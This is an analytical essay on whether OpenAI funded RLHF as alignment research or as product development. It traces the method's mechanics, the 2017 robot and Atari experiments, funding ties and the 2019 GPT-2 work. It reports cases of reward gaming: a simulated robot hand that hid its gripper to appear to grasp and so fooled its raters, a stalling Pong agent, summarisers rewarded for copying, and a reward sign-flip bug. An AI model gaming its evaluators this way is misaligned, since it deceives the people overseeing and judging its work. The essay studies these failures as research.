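# Did OpenAI invest in RLHF as alignment research or as product development?

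## What RLHF is, and what would show why a company paid for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI developed the method from 2017 with colleagues at DeepMind, another AI laboratory. OpenAI sold no models at the time. By 2022 it was using RLHF to make its paid language models follow instructions, and later that year it used the method to make ChatGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) records that Anthropic, Google and Meta also adopted the method.

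OpenAI has generally presented RLHF as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Sceptics see it as ordinary product development. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient about the field as a whole, argues that alignment researchers are mostly solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". The dispute is hard to settle largely because the training procedure looks much the same either way.

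### How the training works

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and scraps of web-page data. A model of the same size that has been through RLHF and related training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

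OpenAI's best-known method for getting from one behaviour to the other produced InstructGPT, the versions of its GPT-3 model that it trained on human feedback to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps.

The first is demonstration. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as a request for a story about a frog, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This training, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Some came from the contractors and some from users of OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which developers use its models.

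Next come comparisons. A contractor saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers have to fit a formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

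This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already applied it to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, adding up the predicted reward over each clip. The paper compares the model to the Elo rating system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula puts the chance that a labeller picks A at about 73%. If the labeller picks A, the training error (minus the natural logarithm of 0.73) is about 0.31, and the reward model changes little. If the labeller picks B, the error is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.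 The labellers and the instructions the company writes for them, not the formula, determine which answer counts as better.

The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, with no human in the loop. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people think, a model that chases its score too hard will find answers that score well and read badly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

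adjusted score = r − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the supervised model)

If answer A is now 2.7 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 1. If β is, say, 0.2, A's score drops from 2 to 1.8.

OpenAI could have stopped after training the model to imitate demonstrations. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of InstructGPT's creators, Long Ouyang said that demonstrations help get the process going but that the reward model is the critical piece. Lambert notes that RLHF takes more computing, data and time than imitation alone, but carries over better to new kinds of task. So choosing RLHF does not by itself point to a research motive, because a company that only wanted the best model for its customers might well have paid for it.

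### One procedure, two aims

The question is confusing partly because people use "alignment" in two senses. It can mean getting today's models to behave as their users and makers want, or keeping control of future systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Paul Christiano, who once managed OpenAI's alignment team, discussed both in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022). He cared about alignment mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. But he also called existing systems misaligned, in the sense that they often do things their designers did not want, such as when ChatGPT made up facts and then defended them. He thought that working on such failures lets researchers test their ideas about the larger problem.

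RLHF can be described as both alignment research and product development. To someone worried about future systems, it is an experiment to find out whether a machine can learn a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down, how much human time that takes, and where the method fails. The obvious place for it to fail is where people can no longer tell good work from bad, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) names this as the method's fundamental limitation. In the same post, OpenAI said it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but valued it as a building block for more ambitious schemes in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems.

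For a company selling access to a language model, RLHF fixes a commercial defect. Customers want a summary or a product description, but a base model continues their prompt with the kind of text found on the internet. In RLHF, labellers judge which answer better serves the person who wrote the prompt, and training the model on those judgments improves the product.

Alignment research and product development overlap most once a company has customers. OpenAI called its API a very useful environment for alignment research because it supplied feedback on tasks "that our customers are willing to pay money for". A product manager would want the same feedback. Ouyang and colleagues seem to have recognized that this makes the two aims hard to tell apart. They wrote in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them, but do so to get good performance on their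 own particular use, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. This distinction depends on the company's purpose, which an outsider could not see by watching the training run. Casper and colleagues, writing from outside the company, treated RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment and an engineering tool for deployed systems, and called for closer study of how those roles relate.

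### Whose reasons, and what they paid for

People at OpenAI may have had different reasons for supporting RLHF. A researcher may join an RLHF project because she fears superhuman AI. Managers set her team's purpose and can change it even if her views stay the same. The executives who approve the budget may have another reason, such as a product that customers find hard to use. She can be sincere about safety while they fund the work for revenue, so her motives don't show why the company paid. A team's purpose can also change while its name stays the same. By the time of the Arize interview, Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT with Ouyang, was describing a "short term alignment team" that made current models useful and truthful, alongside separate work on problems that might arise later.

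A company's motive for funding RLHF is also separate from the effect RLHF had. Lambert credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's huge success, but that success came in late 2022 and cannot explain a decision that someone made in 2017 without expecting it. Likewise, if RLHF turns out to be useless for controlling superhuman systems, that would not show that its backers only ever wanted sales. An effect becomes evidence of motive once the people deciding can foresee it, so a decision to continue RLHF after customers have shown what they like needs separate treatment from the decision to begin.

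OpenAI's investment in RLHF included staff, computing and labelling, and InstructGPT needed little of the last two. Ouyang and colleagues put the training of their largest RLHF model at 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI put the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, which would average 500 hours for each of 40 contractors. Neither figure includes salaries. Executives could have approved spending this small without a deep commitment to safety or an expectation of much revenue, so the amount is poor evidence of their reasons. Among their lessons for alignment research, the researchers wrote that spending more on aligning existing models was better value for their customers' tasks than training larger ones. A finance department could accept that argument for alignment work without caring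 about alignment.

### What each reading would lead one to expect

On some points, the two readings would lead us to expect different evidence. The record should fit the middle column below more closely if OpenAI was paying for alignment research, and the right-hand column if it was paying for product development.

| | Alignment research | Product development |
|---|---|---|
| When work starts | When researchers see a safety problem, whether or not there is anything to sell | When a product exists or is on the way |
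| Which tasks | Tasks that isolate a question about human judgement, including commercially useless ones | Tasks that customers already bring |
| What the team measures | Where training on approval fails, for example when a model fools its raters | Customer preference, usage, cost |
| Who takes part | Safety researchers choose the project and run it | Product staff set the requirements |
| What gets money next | Ways to judge work that people cannot judge unaided | More labelling, and cheaper or faster versions of what sells |

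Some rows are more useful in some periods than in others. Before OpenAI had customers, the choice of tasks separates the readings fairly well, because a simulated robot's backflip was not a product anyone would buy. After the API opened in June 2020, the choice of tasks is much weaker evidence, because customers' requests were also the most varied and realistic test that an alignment researcher could get. Measurements become ambiguous in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, as one of several proxies for harm, but the same question would also suit a product review. For the later years, the bottom row probably matters most. A company that wanted only a better assistant would have less reason to pay for research on judging systems that people cannot judge, although it would still have some reason, since a tool that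 finds mistakes in computer code also has commercial value.

OpenAI may also have had both motives at once. Stated loosely, this explanation is nearly uninformative because almost any record fits it. To be informative, it must include a claim about what would have happened without one of the motives. One version is that either motive alone would have been enough, so OpenAI would have built RLHF for its products even with no safety researchers on staff. In that case, companies with little interest in safety should have arrived at RLHF on their own at about the same time. Another version is that the project needed both researchers who had the method ready because they worried about future AI and executives who paid to scale it up because it sold. The work should then have stayed small until there was a product to attach it to. It is also possible that the motives differed by level, with researchers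 motivated by safety and the people above them by commercial goals.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

A fact supports one reading over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that reading. OpenAI's habit of calling the work alignment does little to distinguish the two readings here. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, presents the models as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. A company sincerely doing alignment research would very likely use the word, but so would a company developing a product with a method its alignment team had invented, because the word was already attached to the method and made the company look responsible.

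The label is only weak evidence of motive, as some made-up percentages illustrate. If the chance of the label is 95% on the alignment reading and 80% on the product reading, someone who began at even odds should end up at about 54% for alignment. The starting date could count for more. OpenAI published its first RLHF results in June 2017, three years before it had an API to sell. If the chance of so early a start is 60% with an alignment motive and 10% with a product motive, even odds become about 86% for alignment. A reader who thinks AI companies often do speculative groundwork for products they have not yet imagined should raise the 10%.

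The early start also doesn't show what executives were thinking in 2022, because a firm can begin a line of research for one reason and expand it for another. Even in 2017, safety and sales were not the only possible motives. Another was scientific ambition. Christiano and colleagues cited recent worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, but in the same introduction they wrote that learning from hard-to-specify goals could extend the reach of machine learning in general.

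The weight of a statement about motive depends on when it was made and who made it. What people wrote when they made a decision deserves more weight than what they remembered afterwards, because they did not yet know how things would turn out. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called the research representative of its safety team's work. This was more than five years before ChatGPT, so the product's success could not have influenced the description. OpenAI did have an interest inSaying so, though, because the same paragraph invites people who care about such problems to apply for jobs. Ouyang told Arize that the alignment team had been working on the method "with slightly different motivations" from improving the models, but he was recalling this after ChatGPT had taken off, as an OpenAI employee. His recollection is still useful, particularly where documents from the time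 agree with it, but it is not enough evidence on its own.

Admissions that go against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. When OpenAI wrote in August 2022 that "aligning our API is much easier than aligning AGI", it gave up a claim that would have helped its marketing. But the sentence was also useful to the three alignment researchers who signed it, because they still needed funding for harder problems and were hiring.

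## 2015 to 2017: a safety team starts the work

Paul Christiano argued for training AI systems on human judgements before he joined OpenAI. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he published his ideas on a blog about "AI control", his earlier name for alignment. He noted on its index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, that the writing was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He had no employer with a product to improve, so these early posts are a useful check on what he later said about his motives.

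### Christiano's reasons, early and late

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He wrote that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to act in ways they judge well. The alternatives he had in mind included writing down human values as a formula. He expected the simple approach to run into difficulties and thought it might prove unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system that behaves well while people are watching might later do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

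He built it anyway, partly to get other people interested in those difficulties. By his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons, and many alignment researchers agreed. People who think a method will never be practical have little interest in how it might fail once it is in use.

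The more ambitious methods he cared about needed the same techniques. In iterated amplification, for example, a person trains a weak AI system and then uses several copies of it as assistants, which should let the person judge harder work than they could alone. The person and the assistants together train a stronger system, and the cycle repeats. In every round, an AI system has to learn from an overseer whose time is limited. Researchers can't test amplification until they can make that work with an ordinary person judging a simple task.

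Christiano wrote this in reply to people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good, partly by making AI more profitable, so he had some reason to remember his motives favorably. His older writing mostly supports his account. The closest match is Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, a copy of one of his early blog posts. The copy is undated, but the text must be older than the 2017 paper, because in it Christiano proposes, as something still untried, the work that the paper later reported.

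Christiano's example in the post was a system that answers questions in ordinary language. If it were trained to imitate answers that people had written, it would answer as they do even where that suited it badly. It would not learn to outdo them on easy topics, or to admit that it didn't know some common-sense fact instead of guessing. People could instead score the system's own answers, but they would have to keep scoring because the answers change as the system learns. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning at once. He was unsure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers. With comparisons, nobody would need to keep adjusting the scale as the answers improved.

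He gave safety reasons for all of this. He thought methods with more human involvement were generally better for control, and that making involvement cheaper would help those methods compete with others. He also complained that the expense was already "a serious obstacle to concrete research" on AI control. This is nearly the same as the 2023 argument that feedback has to become affordable before anyone can run the important experiments.

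The research areas Christiano recommended in the post were learning from an expert by apprenticeship and getting AI systems to explain their own behaviour. He made no mention of customers, although a question-answering system that holds conversations with users sounds a lot like ChatGPT. He also never claimed that the techniques were good only for safety. In *Reward engineering*, another early post copied on Arbital, he proposed using predicted human judgements in place of real ones. He called the family of techniques that included this one "very broadly useful in AI" and expected it to be especially important for control.

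By November 2016 Christiano was writing about the possibility that people would build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He gave this more than a 10% chance. He imagined reinforcement learning producing a system that runs a business to maximise profit. If the system were powerful enough, it might manipulate people or influence government policy, and nobody had a ready way to train it to serve the shareholders' actual interests instead. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, Christiano described the aim as producing aligned versions of whatever AI systems turn out to work, at nearly the same efficiency. If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

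The slides also outline the amplification plan. An expert trains a weak agent, using feedback or another method, then the two work together to find better decisions, and so on. The first unsolved problem listed is getting the expert to train the weaker agent, which is roughly the subject of the paper published five months later.

The early texts support most of the 2023 account. They don't confirm what Christiano said about other researchers' doubts, which rests on his memory of conversations, but they do show that he saw cost as the obstacle. His underlying worry also seems to have stayed the same. In December 2021, after he had left OpenAI and a year before ChatGPT, he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he was most worried about a world where AI systems do nearly all the important thinking and are not trying to do what people want. He compared this to every human being having ten bad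 employees.

### Simulated feedback or real people

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He first considered an experiment without human feedback, in which a program with access to a game's score would compare pairs of clips and pick the one that had scored more points. This would have been enough to show that an AI system could learn from a practical number of comparisons. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that going straight to real human feedback would be more compelling.

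This story also comes from Christiano's recollection in 2023, but it fits the published experiments, in which the researchers ran both versions side by side. Neither option looks much like product planning, since the simulated version would have been useful only as research and Amodei's argument seems to have been about convincing an audience.

In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors had described a problem they called scalable oversight. A designer may be able to tell good behaviour from bad by asking a person, but asking often is impractical, so the system extrapolates from a few examples and may do harm as a result. One way to deal with this is to have a reward model judge behaviour in the person's place.

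### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues, three of whom worked at DeepMind, tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true score from the agent. They also removed subtler hints. The standard versions of some robot tasks end when the robot falls over, and the agent could have learned something about the goal from that without any human involvement.

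For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call it a tie or say that they couldn't compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the agent kept training against the latest reward model, an average of three models. The system mostly showed people pairs on which the three models' predictions differed.

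| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, except for two tasks that an author judged | Close to ordinary training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial learning on most games, failure on Qbert |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | The authors | Repeated flips, landing upright |
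| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | The authors | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | The authors | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. Human feedback worked better than simulated feedback on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Agents trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true score, perhaps because the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high score later.

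Atari games were harder. Agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to ordinarily trained agents on Pong and BeamRider but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained by real people could not finish the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, people's judgements worked better than the game's own score. An agent pressing buttons at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points to learn from, but the contractors rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking.

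The best-known result became a simulated robot's backflip. The robot's environment had no score for backflips, and a backflip is hard to describe in terms of joint angles and speeds, though anyone can recognise one. Training took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI reported that its researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip.

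The researchers also published failures. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and it repeated the same rally forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the agent had moved into situations where nobody had corrected it. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

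A simulated robot hand failed in a different way. It was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. For anyone worried about future systems, this failure matters more, because the reward model correctly predicted human approval and the humans were wrong. A product team would have wanted to know about it too. But the fix worked only for that scene, and OpenAI described a general problem, which is that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

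This work was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 of computing for an Atari run and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Because the computing already cost about as much as the labelling, they thought reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

### What the researchers said they wanted

The paper's abstract gives no indication that the work was related to safety. It begins with the need to communicate complex goals to systems so that they can "interact usefully with real-world environments". According to the abstract, the method reduces human oversight enough to be practical for the best reinforcement learning systems of the day.

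The announcements differ quite a lot in emphasis. OpenAI opened by presenting the method as a step towards safe AI, because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave the same reason and introduced the work as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. They also had practical use in mind, since they wrote that several hundred to several thousand comparisons were still too many for real-world problems.

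DeepMind's post differs slightly from the paper on the results. In the post, Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, including for teaching new behaviours such as the backflip. According to the paper, the authors themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. The post was harsher about Atari, saying that the method "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout, while the paper records real but limited progress on Breakout with simulated feedback. The post doesn't read like an attempt to make the technology look ready for sale.

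Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray signed OpenAI's announcement, and DeepMind's three co-authors signed theirs. The announcements are therefore good evidence of how the researchers wanted the public and possible recruits to see the project, but weaker evidence of what anyone above them at either organisation thought.

In 2025 the critic Remmelt Ellen quoted the abstract while arguing that the people who went on to found or advise Anthropic, several of whom had worked on RLHF, had sped up AI development and given flawed safety reasons for it. Ellen observed that the abstract emphasized making agents useful, and doing so cheaply enough.

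Ellen is right about the abstract, but the introduction to "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is evidence against the idea that safety was an afterthought. Its second paragraph gives the example of a robot learning to clean a table or scramble an egg. If the designers give the robot a simple scoring rule, it may satisfy the rule without doing what they wanted. According to the paper, this difficulty was behind the worries about misaligned AI raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, and communicating people's actual objectives to AI systems would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

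The introduction also gives Ellen's view some support, since it mentions the hope of extending machine learning before it discusses misalignment. The emphasis on low cost is weaker evidence for her view. Christiano had been writing for some time that expensive feedback held back AI control research, and in his slides he required an aligned system to be nearly as efficient as an unaligned one. A researcher with those beliefs would write about cheap oversight, but so would one who only wanted better robots. The audience probably explains some of the difference as well. If machine-learning researchers thought the approach was impractical, as Christiano remembered, an abstract written for them would naturally begin with evidence that it was practical.

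Amodei described the project in similar terms in an online discussion at the time. He said the method was to add human feedback to a typical reinforcement learning system, mostly without changing its settings, to show that people could get it to do what they want without much extra complication. This is close to Christiano's aim of aligning whatever AI already works. The researchers were therefore deliberately building something that other developers could easily adopt. They thought alignment would fail if it was too burdensome to use, so the fact that companies later found RLHF convenient doesn't show that its inventors were insincere.

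### A nonprofit and its donors

In 2017, OpenAI was a two-year-old nonprofit with no products to sell. It lived on donations, and one of the largest that year came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that counted risks from advanced AI among its priorities. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for general support and did not tie the grant to any line of research. The grant came in March and the RLHF paper in June, but the published terms don't show that the money was meant for RLHF.

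Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence, and it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", along with policy analysis and basic research.

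According to the same document, OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the broader grant and the board seat. OpenAI's leaders therefore wanted to do some safety work, or at least thought it would attract money. Open Philanthropy also wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, so the safety team was a small part of a laboratory with other priorities.

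Open Philanthropy was not a detached judge of the researchers either. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the document before publication. These ties and the review make Open Philanthropy's praise of OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" weak evidence about those leaders. They don't suggest that the concern about AI risk was false. If anything, the ties show how close the researchers were to a community that took the risk seriously.

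Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, offered a less flattering interpretation, reasoning that if the $30 million grant was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The premise is doubtful. Open Philanthropy did write that OpenAI had significant other funding, but $10 million a year is not obviously trivial to a young nonprofit, and OpenAI had asked for money. Still, Hoffman identified a motive other than safety or sales. An organisation with no customers still needs donors and staff, and a reputation for taking safety seriously helps attract both. OpenAI's leaders could have supported the safety team for that reason without sharing its worries or having a product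 in mind.

In the spring of 2017, OpenAI's alignment effort seems to have been a few researchers with a shared interest and a manager who agreed with them. Later descriptions can make the company's commitment look more settled than it was. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that now controls the company, credits Christiano with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. By Christiano's own account, he began with Amodei as his manager and took over a larger team only after its first leader, Geoffrey Irving, had left.

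The evidence that safety motivated Christiano is about as strong as evidence of motive can be, because he had argued for the method on safety grounds before he had any stake in OpenAI. The evidence for Amodei is weaker, though his work in 2016 also suggests a safety motive. Their choice of tasks, and their decision to publish an example of a robot hand that fooled its judges, suggest that neither was working toward a product.

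OpenAI's leaders hired these researchers and let them work, but this required little of them, whatever they believed about the dangers of AI. An Atari run cost about $60 in computing and labelling, and OpenAI had no sales for the project to help or hurt. The leaders had not yet had to decide how much to spend on RLHF when it could also improve a product OpenAI sold.

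## 2018 to 2020: RLHF moves to language models

Paul Christiano was trying RLHF on text in mid-2017, around when OpenAI published its Atari and backflip results. Alec Radford, a colleague who worked on language models, helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and have an early form of amplification running by the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

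Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in the middle of 2017. He and Christiano both thought language was the most important area to study, but Christiano remembered Irving having more conviction. Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback, which finished its first project in 2019.

### Why safety researchers wanted a model that could talk

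Irving proposed going beyond RLHF with debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person who may not know the answer decides which made the better case. The hope is that people can recognise a mistake once an opponent has pointed it out, even in an argument too long or technical for them to check alone. Like amplification, debate depends on AI systems that can read a question and give reasons for an answer, which a simulated robot that does backflips can't do.

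In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued that moving to language mattered for safety because debate and amplification require people and AI systems to communicate, and natural language "is how humans communicate complex ideas". They doubted that the language models of the day were ready for either scheme in full. The nearest thing to a working example came from Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had improved a question-answering system by having debaters quote from a source text. In OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the team added that training on language makes it possible to reward a model for following rules such as "don't lie", a rule that cannot be broken in a game of Pong.

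None of these reasons involves customers. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, before OpenAI had RLHF results on language models, so they can't have invented the idea later to justify a product. But a model that can discuss its answers with a person is also a chatbot, and the researchers knew that conversation mattered for more than safety. Ziegler and colleagues gave dialogue as an example of how RLHF could make models more capable, because it is hard to define the goal of a conversation without input from the person taking part.

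### The 2019 experiments

The team worked with GPT-2, the language model OpenAI had announced early in 2019. They used a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Labellers from the company Scale AI looked at four outputs at a time and picked the best.

Two of the tasks were about style. The model continued a short book excerpt for about a sentence, and labellers chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Five thousand comparisons were enough for each. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description. The researchers also trained a model against a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The model trained on human feedback beat that one 77% of the time, so the labellers' choices evidently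 contained information that the classifier did not capture.

The other two tasks were summarising news articles and posts on Reddit, a discussion site where long posts often end with the writer's own summary, marked "TL;DR". Each task took 60,000 comparisons. The model mostly learned to copy text from the originals, but labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers, who had read the summaries and thought the human-written ones were better.

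| Training | Reddit: sentences not in the post | Reddit: accurate summaries | News: sentences not in the article | News: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 91.7% | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 96.9% | 8 of 30 | 83.6% | 19 of 30 |
| RLHF | 29.0% | 26 of 30 | 2.5% | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 94.0% | 11 of 30 | 69.6% | 20 of 30 |

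The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A sentence copied whole from an article is nearly always true to it, so copying was an easy way for the model to be accurate and easy for labellers to check. The researchers suspected that labellers who wanted to work quickly were picking whichever summary copied. A crude method that always used the first three sentences beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The model copied somewhat more selectively, often taking the opening words of a Reddit post but almost never when the post began with something like "hi" or "okay".

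As with the robot hand in 2017, people had approved of the wrong thing and the reward model had learned to reward it. This result is useful for studying how training on approval fails, but the researchers mostly treated it as a problem with their data. They had picked the same summary or continuation as the labellers only about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% among themselves and 25% for random guessing. They planned to collect feedback in batches so that they could check its quality before using it, as a company that wanted better summaries would also have done.

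One of the project's training runs failed because someone reorganising the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward model's score, so the model was trained to produce whatever people would like least. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, and together the two reversals kept the text fluent. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

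The published reports describe the purpose of this work differently. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they were motivated by language tasks where "supervised data sets are unavailable or insufficient" and where automatic scores are poor substitutes for the real goal. They also said they were interested in human feedback more generally, and at a larger scale, than Florian Böhm and colleagues, who had trained a summariser on human ratings the same year. OpenAI's announcement, signed by the same eight people, gives the motivation as moving "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'".

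Both versions end by calling the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". They probably differ in emphasis because the researchers had different readers in mind, as in 2017. Since the same people stated their motivation in two ways, those statements can't settle the question. The stronger evidence is that they chose to work on language partly to prepare for debate and amplification, which had no commercial use in 2019.

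### Did OpenAI build the GPT models so that it could run RLHF on them?

In December 2024 Anthropic, which Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI, released a filmed conversation among its founders. Discussing GPT-2 and GPT-3, Amodei called RLHF on language models "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones weren't smart enough for it. If he was right, OpenAI's spending on alignment included the cost of building the GPT models, and the few researchers and contractors who worked on RLHF directly accounted for a small part of it.

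Chris Olah, another founder, then added a second reason. He said that scaling was part of the work of the safety team Amodei had started, because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take them, and safety, seriously. Amodei agreed. He had called the first reason the "whole reason" only a few seconds earlier, which suggests that he had been speaking loosely.

Better evidence comes from 2019, when Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He wanted it to be strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Hao published the statement in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), but Amodei made it before he founded Anthropic and before OpenAI sold any language model. According to Hao, he wanted to take human feedback beyond toy environments and found the first GPT model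 too limited, so he worked with Radford on a bigger one. This fits Christiano's account of the LSTM prototype that wasn't worth scaling up.

Radford, however, had his own reasons for building language models. In 2017 he and two colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had shown that a network trained only to generate text could learn to recognise positive and negative sentiment from very few labelled examples. His first GPT model then did well enough for OpenAI to give him more computing power. Hao describes his research as dovetailing with Amodei's safety project, and Christiano remembered the RLHF team's work as happening "in parallel with GPT-2". Neither description suggests that Radford was building a model at the safety team's request.

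The model sizes also weaken the claim, though they don't refute it. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the 2019 experiments used a version about half that size. GPT-3 had 175 billion. The next RLHF paper came out a few months after GPT-3 and trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, about 4% of GPT-3's size. In September 2021, OpenAI reported using RLHF to train the full-size GPT-3 to summarise books. RLHF clearly needed something better than the 2017 prototype, but it got good results from models far smaller than GPT-3. A researcher looking ahead to debate might still have wanted the largest model available.

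When OpenAI was planning GPT-3, several people wanted it to be huge, for different reasons. In Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling transformers, the kind of network that GPT models use. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, hoped to keep raising the company's profile, and Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, was pushing for the most ambitious attempt it could make. Many researchers doubted that such a large increase in size would work, and some argued for scaling up more gradually.

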